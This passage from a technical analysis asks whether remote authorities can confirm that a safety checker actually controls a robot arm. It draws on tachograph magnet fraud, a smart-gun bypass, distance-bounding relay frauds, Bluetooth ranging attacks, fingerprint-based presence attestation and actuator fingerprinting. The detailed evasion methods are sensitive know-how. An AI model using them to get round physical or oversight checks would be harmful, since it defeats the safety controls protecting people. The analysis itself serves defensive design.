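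The vehicle unit must record a "Vehicle Motion Conflict" if the motion sensor gives a speed of zero while the independent source indicates movement for more than one uninterrupted minute. If the sensor gives a speed that is merely too low, the unit may, but need not, record a conflict. The mandatory test therefore covers manipulation that hides driving time, but manipulation that only hides speeding can go unrecorded.

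One minute is a sensible threshold for a rule about hours of driving, because a driver gains almost nothing by hiding less than a minute of driving. The same threshold would be useless for the robot arm, which can injure someone in a fraction of a second. A second motion sensor on the arm would need a threshold based on how quickly the arm can cause harm, but a shorter threshold leaves less time to distinguish an attack from a brief sensor error.

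Officers can miss the conflict even when the vehicle unit records it. Regulators introduced this event to expose the fraud, but the unit keeps it in its own memory, and the European Commission's regulation excludes it from driver cards. Downloading a card took 1 to 5 minutes, while downloading the vehicle unit typically took 15 to 60, and the Commission found that the long wait often led officers to check only the card.

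The second source is also independent only of the motion sensor. Both sources are in a lorry that the haulier controls, and a determined haulier could try to deceive both. The fix makes cheating harder, but the Commission did not expect the new specifications to make it impossible.

### The smart tachograph and its price

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) introduced a second generation, the smart tachograph, which records the vehicle's position at certain points in the working day. If the recorder shows two hours of driving between two positions 500 kilometres apart, an officer can tell that something is wrong without finding a magnet.

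The smart tachograph can also send data by radio to officers at the roadside, according to the technical rules reproduced by EU Monitor. This helps them decide which lorries to stop. The data still comes from the tachograph, so it may not reveal manipulation that the tachograph has failed to detect. But the haulier can't alter what an officer sees, so if the data showed a passing lorry as stationary, the officer would discover the fraud at once.

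Manufacturers told the European Commission that satellite positioning would add 5–10 euros to the cost of each tachograph and the radio link another 5–10 euros. Public authorities faced costs of up to 7.5 million euros for roadside equipment, around 30 million for training officers and 9 million for stricter workshop audits. The Commission expected savings on paperwork to outweigh the costs to hauliers.

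The main drawback was the delay, because the 2009 regulation let vehicles keep working tachographs installed before the new requirements applied. The Commission puts the economic life of a lorry at around eight years, so one registered in September 2012 could have spent its whole working life without a second source of motion data. The Commission had already rejected fitting digital tachographs to lorries with the older paper version, which it considered technically difficult and very costly.

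Later enforcement figures offer only indirect evidence that the changes worked. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)405* (2024), which covers enforcement in 2021 and 2022, reports that overall compliance improved. It links the improvement to a package of road transport laws and mentions risk ratings for companies and remote detection of possible manipulation. None of this isolates the effect of the second motion source. Better targeting also makes the raw detection rate harder to interpret, since officers who stop more of the offending lorries will find more fraud even if the total amount is unchanged.

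### A gun that fired without its owner

A smart gun is closer to the robot arm in that its electronics control whether it can fire. In *Popping a Smart Gun*, Plore (2017) announced three demonstrations on one of the few such guns then on sale. Plore, a pseudonymous electrical engineer, presented the work at the hacker conference DEF CON.

In the first demonstration, the gun would fire although its owner was a considerable distance away. Here the right checker responds from the wrong place, because the authorisation is the owner's but the owner is no longer with the gun. In another demonstration, the gun would fire without any authorisation, although the attacker had never handled that gun before and had not modified it. The remaining demonstration would prevent the gun from firing for its legitimate owner.

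If the gun fired without authorisation, the attacker may have either forged the authorisation or released the firing mechanism by a route that bypassed the authorisation check. BBC News' *Smart gun hacked with cheap magnet*, a video report from the week of the conference, suggests the second explanation, which matches the parallel route. Plore's own text is only a short abstract, without the technical detail needed to establish which explanation is correct.

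Unlike the haulier, a gun owner wants the lock to work. A thief, or anyone else who picks up the gun, would gain from defeating it. A researcher exposed the weakness by testing the product, and the abstract gives no fix or price for one. The case shows what was possible on a single product, whereas the tachograph figures reflect offences that officers found on the road.

### From recorders to proof checkers

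Neither device checks a proof. The tachograph records what a driver has done, and the gun's electronics check whether the user may fire, not whether the shot is safe. The proof-checking designs described earlier also provide no record of attacks on physical machines. Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts are a proposal, and Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock controls access to software tools.

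The comparison is still fair for the in-path claim, because the magnet works regardless of what the recorder computes. It would work equally well if the recorder verified a mathematical proof about every reading it received.

It is harder to infer from the frequency of tachograph fraud how often other safety checkers would be bypassed. Six million vehicles used tachographs, but only four companies made approved digital vehicle units and two made the motion sensors. A manipulation device that worked on one lorry would presumably work on many others, which helps explain why people could buy one ready-made. An operator who wanted to bypass a custom-built checker on a single robot arm would have to work out the method alone. If regulators made a few standard checkers compulsory across an industry, that obstacle would largely disappear.

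## Can response time show that the checker is close by?

A relayed message takes longer to arrive than a direct one, and no signal travels faster than light. If the robot arm's checker answers a challenge quickly enough, the verifier can conclude that the checker is within a certain distance, however good the operator's relay is. Protocols that use this idea are called distance-bounding protocols.

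### From response time to distance

Brands and Chaum published the first such protocol for this purpose in 1993. Ranganathan, Danev and Capkun (2014), in *Low-Power Distance Bounding*, divide a typical protocol into three phases. For the arm, Brands and Chaum's version would go like this:

1. **Commitment.** The checker picks *n* random bits and sends the verifier a commitment to them. This works like a sealed envelope: the verifier can't read the bits yet, and the checker can't change them later.
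2. **Rapid exchange.** The verifier starts a clock and sends one random bit. The checker compares it with the next of its own secret bits and returns 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. The verifier stops the clock when the answer arrives, and the two repeat this for *n* rounds.
3. **Verification.** The checker opens the commitment and signs all the bits it received and sent. The verifier checks the signature, the answers and the times.

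The checker signs only after the clock has stopped, so the slow cryptography doesn't affect the measurement. If *t* is the time for one round, *t*_proc the time the checker needs to work out its answer, and *c* the speed of light, then the checker's distance is at most

*d* = *c*(*t* − *t*_proc)/2.

The division by two is there because the signal has to go out and come back. If the answer arrives after 120 nanoseconds and the checker needs 100 of them, the signal travelled for 20 nanoseconds and the checker is at most 3 metres away. Small timing errors matter a great deal:

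| Time unaccounted for | Distance it can hide |
|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 15 centimetres |
| 100 nanoseconds | 15 metres |
| 1 microsecond | 150 metres |
| 1 millisecond | 150 kilometres |

One of the prototypes that Ranganathan and colleagues compare takes about 100 nanoseconds to process each challenge. A dishonest module that answered at once could therefore appear up to 15 metres closer than it was. An honest checker wouldn't do this, but if its processing time varies from round to round, the verifier has to allow for the slowest honest answer. When the checker answers faster than that, the delay added by a relay can go undetected.

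Some early designs had the module answer in ultrasound. Sound takes about 3 milliseconds to travel a metre, so a few microseconds of processing barely affect the distance estimate. But an attacker could place a second device near the verifier, send it the answer by radio, and have it emit the ultrasound from there. The distance limit holds only if the attacker has no faster channel than the one the verifier is timing, so modern designs use radio.

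### Guessing the bits

An attacker whose relay is too slow to carry the bits in time can still guess them. *Distance-bounding facing both mafia and distance frauds* (Trujillo-Rasua, Martin and Avoine, 2014) notes that answering all *n* rounds at random succeeds with probability (1/2)^*n*. For 32 rounds, that is about one in 4.3 billion.

An attacker can do better against some protocols by querying the distant module in advance. In 2005 Hancke and Kuhn published a simpler protocol for cheap contactless tags, with no commitment and no final signature. The verifier and the tag exchange nonces, and each uses them with a shared secret key to compute the same two lists of *n* bits. In each round the tag returns the next bit from the first list if the challenge is 0, and from the second list if it is 1.

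The relay forwards the nonces and then runs the whole rapid exchange with the tag, using challenges it has made up, before the verifier begins. In about half the rounds the verifier later sends the same bit that the relay made up, so the relay already holds the right answer. In the other half it has to guess, and is right half the time. Its chance in each round is therefore

1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

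*Shedding Light on RFID Distance Bounding Protocols and Terrorist Fraud Attacks* (Peris-Lopez, Hernandez-Castro and colleagues, 2018) gives this derivation for a protocol by Reid and colleagues in which the answers also come from two lists. Over 32 rounds, (3/4)^32 is about one in 10,000.

Brands and Chaum's final signature removes this advantage. An honest checker signs the challenges it received, so if the relay guessed any of them wrong, the signed challenges won't match the ones the verifier sent. The relay has to guess every bit correctly, and its chance of success falls back to (1/2)^*n*. Hancke and Kuhn's protocol would need 78 rounds to match the security of 32 rounds of Brands and Chaum's.

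*Privacy in RFID and mobile objects* (2013) divides distance-bounding protocols for contactless tags into those with a signature and those without, and reports that designers prefer those without. Tags have very little computing power, but a safety checker already signs its attestation, so it could include the timed bits in the same signed message with little extra computation. The authority could then also confirm that the module it timed holds the same key as the module it attested.

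Radio links sometimes corrupt individual bits, so verifiers often accept a few wrong answers. If the verifier accepts up to two errors in 32 rounds, a relay's chance of passing Hancke and Kuhn's protocol rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 150.

Even those odds are poor for the arm's operator, who has to pass every check, whereas a car thief who relays the signal from an owner's key only has to succeed once. The first check would very probably expose the relay, provided that the authority treats a failure as evidence and doesn't just retry until the check succeeds.

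### Which frauds are possible with an honest checker?

Researchers call the plain relay "mafia fraud". Other frauds need a module that cheats. Trujillo-Rasua and colleagues trace mafia fraud to a puzzle Conway posed in 1976, in which a little girl plays postal chess against two grandmasters. She copies each one's moves to the other, so she either beats one or draws with both.

| Fraud | How it works | Possible if the checker is honest? |
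|---|---|---|
| Mafia fraud | An outsider relays messages between an honest verifier and an honest module far away. | Yes |
| Distance fraud | A dishonest module answers too early, or faster than the verifier expects, to appear closer. | No |
| Terrorist fraud | A dishonest module far away helps an accomplice near the verifier, without giving the accomplice its long-term key. | No |
| Distance hijacking | A dishonest module far away lets an honest one nearby carry out the rapid exchange, then claims the result as its own. | Only if another module is dishonest |

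*Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) adds a condition to the definition of terrorist fraud that the dishonest module's help must give its accomplice no advantage in later attacks. Without this condition, the module could hand over its key.

In the arrangements described earlier, the checker is genuine and runs the right code, so mafia fraud is the main threat to the timing. Distance hijacking would require something like a key extracted from an old checker. The operator could let the honest checker on a neighbouring arm answer the timed bits, then use the extracted key to sign the result. This attack fails if the authority accepts only the key registered for this arm.

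Adding protection so that a protocol resists all four frauds can do harm. Peris-Lopez and colleagues examined a 2008 protocol by Kim and colleagues that tries to prevent terrorist fraud by deriving the two lists of answers from the tag's secret key. Anyone who has both lists can work out the key, which discourages a tag's dishonest owner from giving them to an accomplice.

But an eavesdropper can exploit the same property. Cheap tags use short random numbers, so a tag eventually repeats one and produces the same two lists again. Wherever the challenges in the two sessions differ, the eavesdropper has heard one bit from each list and can combine them into a bit of the key. An authority that already trusts the checker's code has little reason to take on this risk.

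### Security chips are slow witnesses

In 2008, Parno considered distance bounding as a defence against the cuckoo attack but rejected it. Security chips then took half a second or more to sign, and Parno points out that light could circle the earth about four times while an average chip computed one signature. The signing time also varied considerably, both between brands and on a single chip.

The verifier could subtract the signing time if it were always the same, but variation in it makes the measurement unreliable. A 1% variation in a half-second signing time is 5 milliseconds, which is enough to hide the round trip to a checker 750 kilometres away.

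By 2020 the chips were faster, but De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues still judged that signing time varied far too much for protocols that tolerate errors of only a few nanoseconds. A protocol like Brands and Chaum's avoids this problem by signing after the timed phase. But the module then needs dedicated hardware for the rapid exchange, such as a radio with a precise clock, and that hardware must be securely wired to the root of trust. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues found no ordinary devices built this way.

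### Fink's experiment

Fink and colleagues tried to detect the relay between an impostor kiosk and the captive original, despite the slow chip, by timing a long series of signatures instead of a single one. In their protocol, a smart card requests a signed reading of the internal clock in the kiosk's security chip, then a series of signed measurements, each with a new nonce, and finally a second clock reading. If the total time matches earlier training runs, the card releases a passphrase that means the kiosk is safe. Otherwise, it releases a different one as a warning.

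A relay escapes detection if the delay it adds is no larger than the normal variation ε:

2(*T*_N + *T*_P) ≤ ε,

where *T*_N is the time a message spends on the relay's link and *T*_P the time the impostor spends handling it.

To estimate ε, Fink and colleagues did several hundred runs of 200 exchanges each on a Dell desktop. A run took about 149 seconds, or three quarters of a second per exchange. They timed the smart cards separately and combined the two variances, so they never tested the whole path from card to chip. They calculated a detection threshold of 0.82 milliseconds at the 95% confidence level, roughly five millionths of the length of a run.

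They estimated the traffic in one run at 1.5 megabytes, including packet headers. A relay that had to carry all of it within 0.82 milliseconds would need a link of 14.8 gigabits per second. They concluded that an attacker would need a cable, possibly an optical fibre, which anyone inspecting the kiosk would see.

This figure probably overstates the attacker's difficulty. The impostor knows in advance which measurements the user expects, so it only has to forward each nonce and return each signature. With a 32-byte nonce and a 256-byte signature, 200 exchanges total less than 58 kilobytes. A link of about 0.6 gigabits per second could carry that in time, and ordinary office networks are faster.

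The delay on each exchange is a more basic limit. Fink and colleagues don't convert their threshold into a distance, but it allows 0.82 milliseconds of added delay over 200 exchanges, or 4.1 microseconds for each. Light travels about 1,200 metres in that time, enough for a round trip to a captive kiosk some 600 metres away. A real relay would have to be closer, because its electronics would also add delay. But a checker on a shelf 3 metres from the arm adds only 20 nanoseconds to each exchange, about a two-hundredth of what the threshold allows.

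The test would also raise many false alarms. The run times fell into clusters 4 milliseconds apart, which Fink and colleagues attribute to device interrupts and the way the operating system shared out processor time. They calculated the threshold from the largest cluster alone. In their sample data, that cluster contains 351 runs. The 46 runs in later clusters were honest, but all would have failed. That is more than one run in nine, and the researchers acknowledge that false alarms are likely.

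Raising the threshold to include the next cluster would stop most of these alarms, but it would also allow a relay 24 microseconds per exchange, enough for light to reach a kiosk 3.6 kilometres away and return. The experiment shows that averaging can extract a surprisingly fine measurement from a slow chip, but the chip is still unsuitable for distinguishing a cabinet from a shelf in the same room.

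### Secure radio ranging in 2025 and 2026

Radios designed to measure distance do much better, and several standards now include protection against attackers. They differ widely in how well it works.

Ultra-wideband radio is the strongest candidate. It spreads its signal over more than 500 megahertz, which allows pulses only nanoseconds long. *Beyond Feasibility* (2026) describes radio chips that record arrival times in steps of about 16 picoseconds, or less than 5 millimetres of travel, although their accuracy in a real room is coarser. The IEEE 802.15.4z standard also provides a scrambled timestamp sequence, a pattern that an attacker can't predict and therefore can't send early. But the sequence is optional, and one of the standard's four modes omits it, so an authority that asked only for ultra-wideband ranging might not get this protection.

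Attackers have nevertheless shortened the distances measured by ultra-wideband radio, as Anliker, Coppola and colleagues (2026) review in *Security Analysis of Time-of-Arrival Estimation via Cross-Correlation under Narrow-Band Conditions*. A receiver can register injected noise as an early copy of the signal, especially when an obstacle weakens the direct path. Leu and colleagues demonstrated a practical attack of this kind in 2022, and Luo and colleagues showed in 2024 how to secure such receivers. If a receiver is designed to favour security over reliability, Anliker and colleagues consider it infeasible to make the signal appear early without knowing the secret sequence. However, such a receiver may also reject some legitimate signals.

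Bluetooth is cheaper and far more common. Version 6.0 introduced Channel Sounding. *Interference-Aware Tone Selection for Bluetooth Channel Sounding* (2026) puts its accuracy at around 1 metre, compared with 3–5 metres for the older method based on signal strength. But Channel Sounding's timing mode uses channels only 1 or 2 megahertz wide. A narrow channel forces the signal to change slowly, so much of each symbol can be predicted from its start.

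Anliker and colleagues exploit this with an analogue filter. If *x*(*t*) is the signal, the filter adds a small multiple of the signal's own rate of change:

*x*(*t*) + Δ*t* · *x*′(*t*) ≈ *x*(*t* + Δ*t*).

The right-hand side is the signal as it will be a moment later. The receiver therefore finds the peak early and calculates too short a distance. The attacker doesn't need to know which bits the signal carries, so unpredictable bits don't prevent the attack.

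In simulations with 100 packets per setting, the filter shortened the measured distance by an average of 17 to 19 metres. A prototype made from off-the-shelf components shortened it by about 20 metres on the narrower channel. The Bluetooth specification suggests three ways of detecting manipulation, but none could distinguish the attack from ordinary noise without also rejecting many legitimate packets.

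Anliker and colleagues tested their attack on a receiver simulated in software, not on commercial Bluetooth chips. A real attacker would also have to follow the radio's jumps between channels within microseconds, a problem they leave to future engineering. Still, Bluetooth's standards body had already disclosed a different distance-shortening attack in November 2025 and added a method to detect it. For the arm, an error of 18 metres could make a checker in the next room appear to be in the cabinet.

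Wi-Fi gained a secure ranging mode in 2023, but few products support it. In *Secure Wi-Fi Ranging Today*, Antonijević, Etzlinger and colleagues (2026) found no sign of it on a recent Google phone. They also found that a development board, advertised by its maker as fully compliant, protected the control messages but not the signal used for timing.

They describe another weakness in networks that use WPA2-Personal, a common form of Wi-Fi security. Anyone who knows the shared password and records a device joining the network can work out that device's keys and use them to forge the reported times and even the protected timing signal. The arm's operator is particularly well placed to do this, because the operator would normally know the factory's Wi-Fi password.

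Wi-Fi ranging also assumes that both ends are honest, because each reports its own timestamps. Antonijević and colleagues call it "trivial" for a dishonest end to falsify the result. This is less of a concern if the authority has attested the checker's code and that code also controls the radio.

### Who holds the clock?

All these radios measure the distance between two nearby devices. The safety authority is in another city, and timing the checker over the internet gives a much weaker result.

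Suppose the authority's server is 200 kilometres from the factory and an answer takes 5 milliseconds. The formula puts the checker within 750 kilometres of the server. If the authority knows the normal delays on the route, it can subtract most of them, but one millisecond of unexplained variation still leaves 150 kilometres of uncertainty. Even with perfect timing, the bound could not be less than 200 kilometres, because the arm is that far from the server. The bound also gives a circle centred on the server instead of the arm.

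Measurements from servers in several cities could narrow the checker's possible location to the region where the servers' circles overlap, which might show that it hadn't gone abroad. But if the authority has registered the checker's key, another site's checker can't answer in its place, and the operator has no reason to move the arm's own checker further than a nearby shelf.

To bound the checker's distance to a few metres, the authority needs a clock it trusts beside the arm. ProximiTEE, designed by Dhar, Puddu and colleagues, takes roughly this approach for computers with Intel's protected enclaves. It attaches a small trusted device, such as a smart USB stick, to the computer, and a remote verifier uses it as a proxy to detect a cuckoo attack. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues object that this is inconvenient and depends on the strong assumption that the device will remain intact in a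 place the verifier doesn't trust.

The arm's operator could get around such a timing device without damaging it, by moving both it and the checker to the shelf. They would still be a few centimetres apart, so the device would give the same result as before. The authority would have to fix the device to the arm in a way the operator can't undo, or send an inspector with a portable one.

An inspector who stands at the arm with an ultra-wideband reader can show that the module holding the registered key is within, say, a metre. This would be weaker evidence without the registered key, because distance doesn't identify a device, as De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues point out, and several arms in the same hall may have checkers within range.

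### A nearby checker with its output disconnected

Suppose the inspector's reader is perfect. The checker is in its cabinet, 40 centimetres from the reader, and a signal takes 2.7 nanoseconds to get there and back. Before the inspector arrives, the operator switches the checker's output to a dummy load and controls the arm through another cable. The checker hasn't moved, so the signal still takes 2.7 nanoseconds, and every answer is correct and signed with the registered key.

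A stricter limit doesn't help, because the distance is the same in both cases. A limit of 30 centimetres would reject both the disconnected checker and the honest one. Response time therefore adds nothing to δ, the measurable difference between the two cases.

The reader can't detect a parallel cable either, because the cable plays no part in the exchange that the reader times. Timing can therefore rule out a checker in another building or, with a good radio, one at the other end of the room, but a checker beside the arm that controls nothing passes every time.

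## Can the checker be tied to one particular device?

Several checkers of the same model may be within range of an inspector's reader, and the inspector can't tell them apart by response time alone. Pairing binds a checker to one particular device or actuator through keys, records or physical features. The authority's register of public keys is a simple form of pairing, and it already rules out arrangement 1, in which another device's checker answers. But the register can be no more reliable than the procedure for deciding which key belongs to which arm.

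### A port or a label

Parno set out two ways for Alice to learn which chip is in her computer, each with its own replacement for the faulty sixth axiom:

- HwSaysOn(*t*, *c*) → On(*t*, *c*). If a secure hardwired connection on computer *c* leads to chip *t*, then *t* is in *c*.
- TrustedPerson(*p*) ∧ PersonSaysOn(*p*, *t*, *c*) → On(*t*, *c*). If a trusted person says that *t* is in *c*, it is.

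The first would need a new socket on the outside of the computer, with a direct connection to the security chip that malware can't interfere with. Parno considered this the most secure option, because Alice has no secret to keep and can't plug her fob into the wrong socket. But manufacturers would have to agree on a new connector, which he thought unlikely. Existing sockets don't work, because malware can control the path between the socket and the chip. A special button that starts a trusted program could help, but Alice would have to press it before connecting her fob. The fob can't detect the press, so malware could deceive her if she got the order wrong.

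The manufacturer could print a barcode on the case containing a hash of the chip's public key. A user would photograph it with a phone, which would then accept only signatures from that key. But the phone might have malware, and an attacker could stick a different barcode over the one on a public kiosk. Among the options that manufacturers might realistically adopt, Parno prefers a printed string of letters and digits, which the user can type into a simpler device than a phone.

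A third party could also sign a certificate stating which chip is in which machine. Parno objects that the third party would first have to find this out by one of the same methods. The certificate would also have to describe the machine clearly enough for Alice to recognise it.

The safety authority with its register is a third party of this kind. On installation day, an installer has to stand beside the arm and read the checker's key. The register ties the key to the cabinet door if the installer reads it from a label there, or to the checker if the installer plugs a reader into the checker's port. Neither record involves the motor, so both remain true if the operator later moves the checker's board to a shelf.

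### What each identifier is attached to

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can deliberately reproduce. One common type uses ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, depending largely on small differences between its transistors. The resulting pattern is almost the same each time a given chip starts up, but varies widely between chips. Error correction turns this pattern into a stable secret key, which the chip can regenerate at each startup instead of storing permanently.

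A PUF makes it harder for the operator to copy the checker's key into another computer. It doesn't stop the operator from moving the checker, because the silicon moves with the board. Other common identifiers have similar limits:

| Method | What it ties together | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Printed label | A public key and a casing | Take the board out of the casing |
| PUF | A secret key and a piece of silicon | Move the board with the silicon on it |
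| Seal | Two parts, until someone breaks the seal | Use a connector that has no seal |
| Register | A key or serial number and the name of an arm | Rearrange the parts without telling the authority |
| Serial number stored in a motor's position sensor | A number and the sensor | Fit the sensor to another motor |

Of these, only a seal protects a connection. A seal across the plug between the checker and the drive would show whether anyone had unplugged it. Seals would also have to cover the drive's service port, any network socket and the motor's power leads to rule out a parallel route. Someone would have to visit the arm to inspect the seals, and the trade in fake tachograph seals suggests that a quick look may not be enough.

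Registers can be much stricter than a list kept by one organisation. Sakurai describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations that records which processor is at which physical location. Its evidence can include a visit by members or tamper-evident radio tags, and a new entry needs a majority vote. Sakurai considers this costly, but it addresses Parno's objection because someone must establish where the chip is. An equally careful register for the arm would show where the checker was on the day of the visit.

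### An inspector beside the arm

An inspector could find out which checker is in the arm during the check itself, instead of relying on an old record. *Presence Attestation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2017) proposes ways for people to do this with their own phones and laptops. The user first runs an ordinary attestation, which also gives the verifier a secret key shared with the module that answered. That module could still be anywhere. It then reports something about its physical surroundings, authenticated with the key, and the user or the verifier checks whether the report fits the device in front of the user.

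In the simplest scheme, the module reports its position from satellite navigation and the user checks it on a map. This exposes a relay to another city, but the position is accurate only to within 5–10 metres, so an accomplice's device nearby can still pass the check. An attacker with radio equipment can also fake the satellite signals.

In another scheme, the user picks a random object or scribbles something on paper, and photographs it with the device under examination. The trusted software takes the picture directly from the camera's memory, where malware can't insert an image, so an attacker can't use software alone to feed the scene to an accomplice's device. But the accomplice could display the scene on a screen and have the distant device photograph it. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues doubt that an ordinary user could tell such a photo from a direct one, and add that a second device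 in the room could photograph the same object.

The strongest scheme combines a picture with a time limit. The verifier displays a random image on its screen, and the device photographs it. A relay has to display the image on a second screen and photograph it again, which takes longer. If a screen takes τ_dis to draw an image and a camera takes τ_cam to deliver one, the slowest honest answer takes

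τ_dis + 2τ_cam.

The second τ_cam is there because the camera may just have started a new frame when the image appears. The fastest relay with similar equipment takes

2τ_dis + 2τ_cam.

With a screen that takes 16 milliseconds and a camera that takes 33, an honest run should take at most 82 milliseconds and a relay at least 98. In 50 honest runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, the slowest took 81.7 milliseconds. The fastest relay that Zhang and colleagues measured took 110, so the 82-millisecond limit separated every honest run from every relay measured. Ordinary software can take part because the margin is in milliseconds, whereas radio distance bounding needs nanosecond timing.

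An attacker with a faster screen could shrink that margin, so Zhang and colleagues extended the scheme to send images in both directions. The limit for an honest device rises to 164 milliseconds, and their fastest relay took 220 milliseconds. However, that relay used ordinary digital cameras. By their formula, the scheme is guaranteed to detect a relay with near-instant equipment only if the honest device's screen is slower than its camera, and in the prototype the screen was faster. With the prototype's figures, such a relay could take as little as 147 milliseconds and pass. A camera that takes 120 frames a second would restore a margin of about 8 milliseconds per round.

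Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could hide a camera near the verifier's screen and wire it to the accomplice's device. This needs no second screen, so it adds no detectable delay. An outsider might struggle to install a camera in the right place in an office, but the arm's operator owns the factory and can install whatever the attack requires.

### A fingerprint as the challenge

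De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues use a human fingerprint as the challenge, but not to identify the person, so any finger will do. Adapted to the arm, with a fingerprint sensor on the checker, the protocol would go like this:

1. The inspector presses a finger on the authority's reader, which extracts 20 points where the ridges of the fingerprint begin, end or split.
2. The reader draws a random challenge, locks it with the fingerprint, and sends it over an encrypted connection to whichever checker has answered.
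3. The inspector presses the same finger on the sensor of the checker in the cabinet.
4. That checker uses the new print to unlock the challenge, signs it and returns the signature.

If the operator has relayed the connection to another checker, that checker receives the encrypted challenge. But the finger is at the checker in the cabinet, which can't decrypt the challenge.

Two readings of the same finger are never identical, so De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues build the lock with a method called a fuzzy vault. The reader turns the challenge into the ten coefficients of a polynomial *P* of degree 9, and encodes each fingerprint point as a number *p*. The vault contains the 20 genuine pairs (*p*, *P*(*p*)), mixed with 200 random pairs that don't lie on the polynomial. Ten genuine pairs are enough to reconstruct *P*, so the second reading only needs to match ten of the 20.

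Someone who chose ten pairs at random would pick only genuine ones about once in 320 billion attempts. A fast computer could eventually try that many, which is a good reason to keep the vault encrypted on its way to the checker.

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built a prototype on a Raspberry Pi with an external fingerprint sensor and tested the matching on a public fingerprint database. With a polynomial of degree 9, the matching accepted almost no wrong fingers but rejected the right finger one time in five. If failures are independent, a second attempt reduces this to one in 25. Retries are less dangerous here than in distance bounding, because a relay that fails has almost no better chance the next time. Unlocking the challenge took just over a second.

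They also describe a version for a remote verifier. The inspector brings a phone that the authority has already identified and uses the phone's sensor for the first reading. The protocol still works if the phone's operating system is compromised, as long as the phone's root of trust is sound. This would suit an authority in another city, but the authority would still have to send someone to the arm.

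The protocol fails if the attacker has already made a copy of the finger. An inspector who visits regularly leaves fingerprints all over the factory, so it might be safer to choose a different finger, or a different inspector, each time.

De Oliveira Nunes et al. and Zhang et al. both exclude attacks that alter the hardware. For example, the operator could leave the camera or fingerprint sensor in the cabinet and connect it by a longer cable to the checker on the shelf. A few metres of cable add nanoseconds of delay to a test with a margin of milliseconds, and the fingerprint protocol has no time limit. If the sensor is built into the checker's sealed case, the inspector at least knows which box holds the registered key. The inspector could then trace the box's cables by eye, which may be more informative than the protocol.

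### Two roots of trust in one machine

*Proof of Cloud*, a recent paper by Rezabek and colleagues, describes a design that automates pairing in cloud computing, called Data Center Execution Assurance. It requires evidence from two sources and checks that both refer to the same machine. One source is the processor manufacturer, whose keys support the attestation of a protected virtual machine. The other is the cloud provider, which certifies the Trusted Platform Modules in its own data centres.

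When a customer rents a whole physical server, the binding works as follows:

1. As the server starts, the processor measures its software, including the program that provides a virtual TPM, and stores the results in the physical TPM.
2. The physical TPM seals the virtual TPM's signing key, so that the key is available only if these measurements are as expected.
3. The virtual machine puts a hash of the matching public key into its own attestation, which the processor's keys protect.
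4. The verifier checks both statements against the same fresh nonce, and compares the measurements that appear in both.

This is meant to stop the mix-and-match attack described earlier, because the attacker would have to make the keys, nonces and measurements from two different machines agree. Rezabek and colleagues formally prove that their design resists relays, assuming that nobody tampers with the processor, the TPM or the server hardware. They also exclude compromised supply chains and hardware flaws not yet known. They concede that the guarantee is weaker when the provider runs the virtual TPM itself, because it then depends on the provider operating it honestly.

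Sakurai's TEE Anchor reaches a similar result without a TPM, using certificates for processors' unique numbers. The organisation that manages a processor reads its number from evidence signed by the manufacturer, then certifies that number. The verifier checks the manufacturer's attestation and the organisation's certificate separately, and accepts only if both contain the same number.

The relay that TEE Anchor stops is simpler than mix-and-match. An attacker runs the workload on a computer at home, obtains a genuine attestation from it, and presents it with a certificate that a respected organisation has published for one of its own machines. The two machines have different numbers, so the verifier rejects the pair. The check still works if the attacker has extracted the home computer's attestation key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the home computer's number.

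In tests on two Intel systems, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. Sakurai cites around 300 milliseconds for a statement from a virtual TPM and 550 for one from a physical TPM. But Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines, and makes the organisation responsible for keeping those machines secure.

In both designs, and in the shared-key method of *PRA-TLS* described earlier, the two paired things are either on the same processor or inside the same server. An operator would need considerable skill to separate them without breaking something. The arm's checker and drive, however, are separate boxes connected by a plug. If each had a security chip and the authority registered both, the operator could leave both chips in place and drive the motor from a third box.

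Data Center Execution Assurance and TEE Anchor also trust whoever controls the building, and for the arm that is the operator.

### Recognising the actuator by how it moves

Since an ordinary motor can't sign anything, the authority might try to recognise it by its physical behaviour. In *Time Constant*, Ahmed, Prakash and colleagues (2024) did this for valves and pumps in water treatment. When a controller signals a motorised valve to open, the valve takes time to move, and the water then takes time to reach full flow. Small manufacturing differences affect the first delay, while the pipes and pressure affect the second. A downstream flow sensor records the combined delay, which serves as the actuator's fingerprint.

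Ahmed and colleagues operated five valves of the same model several hundred times in a laboratory loop with two tanks. Each valve had its own typical pattern, with a few overlaps. They then studied two valves of one model and two pumps of another at SWaT, a working water treatment plant built for security research. They measured these devices repeatedly, calculated eight features, such as the statistics and frequency content of the delays, and trained a classifier to identify which of the four devices had moved.

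The two best versions of the classifier identified the device correctly every time, for both opening and closing. A third version was right 94–96% of the time, and a fourth only 38%, compared with 25% for guessing.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they seem, because the classifier had only four devices to choose from and a valve behaves quite differently from a pump. The devices were also in different parts of the plant, so the classifier may partly have recognised the surrounding pipework rather than the devices themselves. The authority has a harder task, because it must distinguish the registered motor from any other motor of the same model that the operator might buy. The laboratory test with five matching valves in one loop is closer to that task, and the overlaps appeared in that test.

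For the arm, the checker could command a standard movement with no load, measure how the current and speed change in the first fraction of a second, and include the result in its signed answer. This is the first method that addresses the dummy load (arrangement 4). A spare motor on a bench would have slightly different windings and friction, and it would also have much less to move unless the operator attached something resembling the arm. This fingerprint therefore increases δ, the measurable difference between an honest arm and a displaced checker.

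The operator could respond by moving the registered motor to the bench, attaching a suitable weight to it, connecting it to the checker, and fitting a new motor to the arm. The fingerprint would still tie the checker to the registered motor, but that motor would no longer move the arm.

A fingerprint also can't show where a command came from. Ahmed and colleagues ran a simpler detector in the live plant for ten hours while a script launched 521 attacks of seven types. The detector raised an alarm when an actuator's delays differed from their usual values. It caught every attack that repeatedly switched actuators on and off, because the water never had time to settle. It caught only 17% of the attacks that froze a flow sensor's readings at a false value, since no actuator had to move.

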